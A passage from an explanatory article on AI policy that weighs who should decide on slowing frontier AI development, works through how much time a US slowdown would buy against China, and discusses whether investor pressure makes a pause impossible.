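Others object that private companies shouldn't decide how fast such a technology arrives, though so far they mostly have. As Basu puts it, the White House left the companies to police themselves, and under Pachocki's proposal each company would score itself on its own code. People who might lose their jobs or their safety have no say in either arrangement.

Amodei agrees in part, which is why he wants a law. He thinks the public should use the extra time to deliberate about AI, and that companies should no longer make the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. Lifland expects a government's decisions to be disputed too, because the science of assessing these risks is still poor, but he prefers that to trusting companies to judge their own work.

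The government isn't neutral either. In the Pentagon dispute, a federal judge found that officials had penalized Anthropic mainly for its views. Officials who could block a model might use that power against a company they disliked, or approve an unsafe model from a company they favored. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Courts could then require the agency to give its reasons, though the model might be out of date by the time a court ruled.

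### China

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would let China take the lead. Amodei gives this concern as one of his reasons for rejecting a full pause. But according to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose, and wants to keep export controls on chips.

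A simple calculation shows how much time this can buy. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and cuts its speed in half, while China continues at full speed. China draws level after

8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16 months

In those 16 months, American companies make only eight months' worth of progress, so safety researchers gain eight extra months. The gain is the same at any reduced speed, so slowing down alone can't give researchers more time than the original eight-month lead. Even if American companies stopped completely, China would catch up in eight months.

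If export controls hold China to three quarters of its former speed, it takes 32 months to catch up, and American researchers gain 16 months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so his plan needs either a long lead or effective controls. Chinese companies also learn from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them a little further, but the calculation doesn't include this effect.

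Lifland wants far more time than this, so he would pause American AI research now to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a possible deal in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, restricts dangerous research and tracks chips to verify compliance.

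No such agreement is close, but the United States and China have taken a much smaller step. Amodei notes that the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Sharing these reports would give both countries at least some of the information they need to agree on how to prevent such incidents.

### Whether investment makes slowing impossible

Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that a pause was "literally impossible" because Elon Musk, for one, would never slow down. This is plausible because people who invest very large sums in AI companies expect rapid growth. Basu writes that on the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

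A joint slowdown would remove only part of the financial pressure. If every company waited three months, none would lose customers to a rival with a newer model. But they would still have to pay for the chips they had reserved, and sales that depended on newer models would come later. They could recover some of the cost by using the idle chips to serve customers, if enough customers wanted their existing models.

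Giansiracusa's claim of "zero chance" was too strong. Since he made it, both OpenAI and Anthropic have held back training, and Anthropic did so less than two weeks after going public. Musk signed the accord, though it didn't require him to slow down. But each company chose its own delay, and the delays lasted only weeks. No frontier developer has yet accepted a delay long enough to make it lose the lead, or one that somebody else could enforce.
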